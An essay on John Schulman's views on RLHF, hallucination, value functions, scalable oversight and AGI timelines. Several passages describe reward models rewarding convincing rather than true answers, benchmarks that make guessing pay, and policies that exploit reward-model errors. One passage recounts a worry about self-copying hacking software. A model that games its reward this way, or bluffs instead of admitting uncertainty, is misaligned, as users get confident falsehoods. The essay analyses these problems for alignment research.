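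OpenAI's reward model learned from comparisons rather than fixed scores like these, and Schulman said in the lecture that a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. In WebGPT's sigmoid formula, the difference between two answers' scores depends on how often raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time, the correct answer scores 1 point higher. For a wrong answer to score 3 points below "I don't know", raters would have to prefer "I don't know" 95% of the time. If they miss most errors and prefer it only 52% of the time, the difference shrinks to about 0.08 points. The model then scores higher on average by answering whenever it has more than about a 7% chance of being right.

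*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know", always guessing earns the model the most reward.

Long answers are harder still. Schulman said they usually mix correct and incorrect information, as when 100 lines of code contain one error. Others are misleading without being strictly false. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He hoped that other AI models could eventually help raters keep up. In the abstract of a machine-learning conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) called RLHF a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual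 one. For truthfulness, the raters' beliefs are a proxy for the truth, and the reward model's predictions are a proxy for the raters' judgments.

### OpenAI's explanation two years later

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traced hallucination to two causes. The first is pre-training, which they show would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one. Under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, can't be inferred from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training alone.

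This makes calibration seem less of a solution than it did on TalkRL. A calibrated raw model still makes errors if it answers every question, so it has to use its uncertainty to decide when not to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every language model, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to all others.

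Their second cause is how the field tests its models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know", which gives developers who want high scores a reason to build models that guess. In his lecture, Schulman had put more of the blame on demonstrations and the limits of human raters. The two accounts are compatible, but the newer one implies that a developer could fix the training data and still face pressure to reward guessing.

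Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule like the one in the table, except that each question includes the required confidence. For a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 9 at 90% and 3 at 75%, although the paper misprints the 3 as 2. Because the threshold is explicit, examiners can vary it and check whether a model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

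The rule works well for exams, where the grader has the correct answer, but it helps less with the long answers that worried Schulman. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a 100-line program with one bad line would count the same as one with 100 bad lines. They acknowledge that it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination instead, but a grader would still have to find the errors.

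## How did he choose research problems, and what did he expect of alignment and AGI?

WebGPT was OpenAI's second attempt at an agent that could use the web. The first, World of Bits, started very early in the company's history. Its team wanted to give an agent an instruction, such as finding a building's address, and let it search the web or open Google Maps for the answer. The agent had to work from the pixels on the screen. Schulman told TalkRL that this "obviously didn't work very well" and was much too early, so OpenAI abandoned the idea for a few years.

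Web browsing by AI became feasible once OpenAI had good language models, which could read pages as text. Schulman had no objection in principle to shortcuts like this. On Manifold, he said that applying AI to any task involves some cheating to connect the computer to it, and that the purest way to play Dota would be to have a robot press the keys. World of Bits had tried something close to the pure version of web browsing, so its agent had to learn to see, read and plan at once.

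The WebGPT team also split up the problem by starting with trivia questions from a public set called TriviaQA. The team already knew that a language model could write a good long answer from supplied snippets of text, but didn't know whether a model could browse. Trivia questions tested this quickly, without anyone having to judge a long answer.

Schulman was also willing to drop specialized methods when a general one worked as well. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on meta-learning, which trains a system to pick up new tasks quickly. By 2022 he thought models handled long sequences so well that meta-learning was just a special case of learning, and perhaps needed no algorithms of its own. This fits his preference for methods with little handcrafting, and his view that data quality often matters more than algorithmic detail.

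He didn't look to the brain for designs either, although he had started his doctorate in neuroscience. He told Manifold that the common claim that the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which process images, was a stretch, because these networks apply the same weights to every part of an image and a brain can't do that. He found introspection more useful as a guide to what a network should be able to do. For example, people solve some problems by listening to their own mental monologue for a while and coming up with a plan. He thought this differed from pattern recognition only in taking more steps of computation, which made it harder to train.

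The reasoning models of 2025 fit this picture well. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote in a year-end review that models trained on maths and code puzzles learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Dead ends and early starts

In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, Schulman returned to OpenAI's early failures. One was Universe, which collected many video games and web tasks and trained one agent on all of them, in the hope that it would become generally capable. According to TeamDay's summary, *John Schulman*, he thought the idea was deeply correct but about a decade too early. The system was unwieldy and the models didn't generalise. He added that it may be normal for research projects to end up off the main line of progress.

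Calling a failure "too early" involves some hindsight, since one could say it of almost any project that someone later revives. The explanation is more useful if one can name what was missing. World of Bits lacked a model that could read, and Universe probably lacked the broad knowledge that pre-training now supplies before any trial and error begins. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for language models, including ones that teach them to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

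Later practice has only partly followed Universe's plan to train one agent on everything together. The newsletter Interconnects reports that 2026 training recipes often produce many specialist models, each trained with its own RL, and then merge them into one.

Schulman also told Cursor that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, researchers mainly didn't know what to build. That makes it harder to tell a researcher which ideas to wait for, because ChatGPT depended on working out how to combine its ingredients more than on waiting for them.

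### RLHF as a single choice

On TalkRL, Schulman described RLHF as a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player pulls one of several levers, gets a payout, and the round ends. In the contextual version, the player first sees information relevant to the choice. For a language model, this context is the question x, the lever is a complete answer y, and the payout is the reward model's score r(x, y).

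He also called it a kind of model-based RL. A robot that plans ahead usually needs a learned model of its surroundings, for example to predict what will happen if it pushes a door. A language model doesn't need one to write, because adding a word just makes the text one word longer. The unknown part is the human rater, and the reward model takes the rater's place. Once contractors have made their comparisons, researchers can train the policy against the reward model as often as they like.

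Best-of-n sampling uses the same substitute for planning. Schulman agreed when Chauhan compared it to model predictive control, in which a controller simulates several courses of action and takes the most promising one.

WebGPT fit the one-step description poorly, since it could take up to 100 browser actions before receiving its only score. This is still a bandit problem, but only if the whole browsing session counts as one very large choice.

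### Where did the value function go?

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to book a trip and picks the wrong date at step 30. Its only reward is a 0 at the end, which doesn't show where it went wrong. A value function, V, estimates the reward still to come from any point. If V was 0.7 before step 30 and 0.1 after it, the drop of 0.6 singles out that step. In general, the signal for step t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

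where s_t is the situation at step t and r_t is any reward received there. (This version leaves out the usual discount on later rewards.) Generalized Advantage Estimation, which Schulman developed during his doctorate, adds up these signals over many steps and gives less weight to the later ones.

He expected longer tasks to need a Q-function, which makes a similar estimate for a particular action. When a model is only writing text, the two estimates are nearly interchangeable, because the value of adding a word is the value of the text with that word added. They differ more when an agent acts on something it can't predict, such as a live website.

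PPO normally trains a value model, also called a critic, alongside the policy. To debug a large training run, Schulman looked at how often PPO was limiting updates, how far each update moved the policy, and the critic's explained variance:

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Here R is the reward the policy went on to receive. A score of 1 means the critic predicts R perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

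Critics, or separate value models, have often done badly on reasoning. *VinePPO* reports that they barely beat a random baseline at comparing alternative next steps. Many developers stopped using them. According to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simpler methods without a critic save memory, and one of these, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), became particularly popular for reasoning.

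GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before rescaling. Every step in an attempt gets the same signal, so if one bad step makes a 50-step attempt fail, the 49 good steps are penalized as much as the bad one. With enough attempts, much of this error averages out.

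*VinePPO* keeps the step-by-step signal but replaces the critic. It goes back to a point partway through a solution, has the model continue from there several times and averages the scores. On two sets of maths problems, this beat PPO and took as little as a third of the time. The method suits text because software can restart a text from any word, but software can't undo an email that a customer has already received.

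Long reasoning has therefore not required the learned value function that Schulman expected for multi-step tasks, but it is an imperfect test of his argument. A maths problem may take thousands of words to solve, but the model still gives one response to one question and receives one score. Schulman was talking about conversations in which the reward comes late and about real systems that are hard to simulate. He also said a Q-function would be needed if the method was to be sample-efficient, and a lab with enough computing power can make up for inefficiency with more attempts.

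In the Cursor interview, he acknowledged that value functions were unpopular, according to daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends scaling RL and building research institutions*. TeamDay adds that he expected them to return as tasks get longer. Some researchers are already trying to bring them back. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue that critics fail partly because they must predict a value in one shot, and propose critics that generate text instead. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts its use of the critic and is named after explained variance, the statistic Schulman used for debugging. Still, he has now made much the same prediction twice without giving a date, so it is hard to prove him wrong.

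Schulman asked where the reward comes from, and in 2022 he said that any real-world use needed people to judge what the system did. The RLHF Book describes a newer method, RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a positive score for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This gives maths and code something like a game score, and Karpathy called the method the major new training stage of 2025. But no such program can grade an explanation of opportunity cost, the book's example, so Schulman's point still holds for that kind of work.

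### Trying and being able

Schulman told TalkRL that he thought of alignment mostly as getting a model to try to do the right thing, as distinct from making it capable of doing so. If a raw model could give the right answer but imitates a badly informed writer instead, that is a failure of alignment, whereas if it never learned the answer, it lacks the capability.

This suggests a rough test. If a small amount of training fixes a fault, the model probably already had the ability. About 30 examples were enough to stop the early chat model from claiming that it could send emails, so that fault was mostly an alignment problem. The test is less useful when raters can't tell whether the fault is fixed.

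The definition also leaves open who decides what "the right thing" is. According to Buteau, in *Lessons from John Schulman*, Schulman counted this question as part of alignment by 2026. He said that people must work out what they want from AI systems as well as make the systems pursue it reliably, and that deciding what they want will remain a human job even if models do much of the technical work.

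Chauhan asked about a plan that OpenAI had recently published. The company would first train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research. Schulman said he was already doing some work on assisted evaluation, and that automated alignment research was the furthest off.

Schulman thought raters would increasingly need help judging models' answers. They can supervise a model fairly easily while it is worse than they are at a task, or about as good. Supervision becomes much harder when the task is very difficult or draws on many kinds of technical knowledge. So he and his colleagues were exploring a method in which one model writes an answer, a second points out flaws in it, and the rater reads both before judging the answer.

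A rater might need an hour to find the one error in a 100-line program, but if a critique points to line 63, the rater only has to check that line. A false accusation is quick to dismiss for the same reason. The bigger danger is that the critic misses an error, especially if both models learned from similar data and tend to miss the same errors. If that happens, the rater may trust the program more than before.

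Schulman remained interested in this sort of arrangement. According to daily.dev, he discussed training generators and verifiers together in the Cursor interview. He also still liked training models by having them play games against one another, because a model that plays copies of itself meets stronger opponents as it improves.

### Does RLHF leave a model unsure what people want?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on Schulman's PhD committee, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that giving a powerful agent a fixed objective is dangerous, and that the agent should instead try to do what people want while staying uncertain about what that is. Schulman said he totally agreed. Someone can ask for a little more of something without wanting an agent to take it to the extreme, and an uncertain agent will be more careful not to disturb things that might matter.

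For example, suppose an assistant is deciding whether to delete some old files. It sees a 70% chance that the user would be glad of the space, which makes deleting them worth +10, and a 30% chance that the user needs the files, which makes it worth −20. Deleting them without asking has an average value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Because the assistant is uncertain what the user wants, it does better to ask first. It then deletes the files only if the user agrees, which has an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus a little for the interruption.

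Schulman saw RLHF as a practical way to move towards this behaviour. An obvious objection is that during RL, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and the policy is trained to raise that score as if it measured exactly what people want. The policy gets the same +1 for deleting the files whether the reward model's prediction is near-certain or an average of a good outcome and a terrible one. In 2024, Karpathy called the reward model just a "vibe check" in remarks that Willison quoted.

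The best reply is that raters can also score asking. If they prefer an assistant that checks before it deletes anything, the reward model will learn to favour checking, and so will the policy. Researchers can also correct the reward model with new rounds of comparisons, and the penalty on drift is a crude form of caution.

This supports Schulman's claim that RLHF is a step in Russell's direction, and he claimed no more than that. However, the uncertainty is mostly in the researchers' procedure rather than in the agent. Russell's agent would become more careful in an unfamiliar situation because it would know less about what people want. An RLHF-trained model will do so only if the caution it learned from familiar cases happens to carry over. Schulman's warning that policies exploit the reward model's errors suggests that we shouldn't count on that.

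Verifiable rewards move away from Russell's picture. This hardly matters for a maths problem with one correct answer, but a program can pass every test its developers wrote and still not do what they wanted.

Buteau reports that Schulman has proposed, as a safeguard, requiring AI systems to get informed human approval before taking consequential actions, while acknowledging that this would slow the systems down and give up some of their benefits.

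### What worried him in 2019

Schulman had thought about very powerful AI since high school, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and found it persuasive. The book predicts that machines will eventually improve themselves at an accelerating rate, making the future impossible to foresee. When Hsu asked him on Manifold whether OpenAI's attitude was "AGI or bust", he answered, "Pretty much, yes." Hsu said that surveys of AI researchers typically put AGI 50 to 100 years away. Schulman was fairly sure that the median guess inside OpenAI was under 50 years, and he placed himself towards the early end, though not at the extreme.

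The hosts were worried about small drones that could recognise a face and carry an explosive. Schulman wondered whether people could build defences, such as very fast laser turrets, and wasn't sure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. He was more concerned about software that could hack into systems and instantly copy itself any number of times. "Instantly" may be a little strong, since each copy needs a machine to run on. GPT-2 would fit on an ordinary computer, but a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

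Hsu suggested that people might be just smart enough to build AGI but not smart enough to make it safe, and should perhaps use genetic engineering to become smarter first. Schulman agreed that smarter people would be more likely to succeed. But he hoped people were already smart enough to build safe AGI, and thought they probably were.

Schulman thought most about the meaning of human life once machines are smarter than people. This problem would remain even if alignment succeeded and the machines valued humanity. Hsu mentioned Ted Chiang's science fiction, in which people are left trying to understand scraps of the machines' discoveries. Schulman, who loved Chiang's work, wasn't sure people would be happy in such a world.

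### "Five years or so"

In October 2022, a TalkRL listener asked Schulman for his median estimate of when AGI would arrive. He said it was not too far away, and that he expected AI to do most jobs, though not all, better than humans in "five years or so". He expected a gradual process over 10 or 15 years, because people would keep finding things that AI was very good at and areas where they wanted to stay in control.

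He also expected several false starts, in which people would proclaim a model to be AGI and notice what it couldn't do only after using it for a while. Each model might be superhuman at most things and still have weaknesses.

The five years end in October 2027. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. For programming, the forecast looks about right, perhaps cautious. But "most jobs" also includes nursing, cooking and building work, which need capable robots, and Schulman had explained in 2019 why progress in the physical world would be slow.

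In December 2025, Patel argued that most jobs depend on skills specific to a company or a situation, and that AI had no robust and efficient way to learn them. He gave the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. But a person can learn such a task on the job, without anyone building a training set for it, and then learn the next one. Schulman was bothered by a similar weakness in the Dota system, which couldn't learn from a single defeat. Models have improved a great deal since Patel wrote, but showing that AI is better than people at most jobs still requires testing it on whole jobs, including this kind of learning.

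Schulman was predicting what AI would be able to do, and he expected the change in who does the work to continue until sometime between 2032 and 2037. The fact that employers still rely on people for most work is therefore weaker evidence against his forecast than it might seem.
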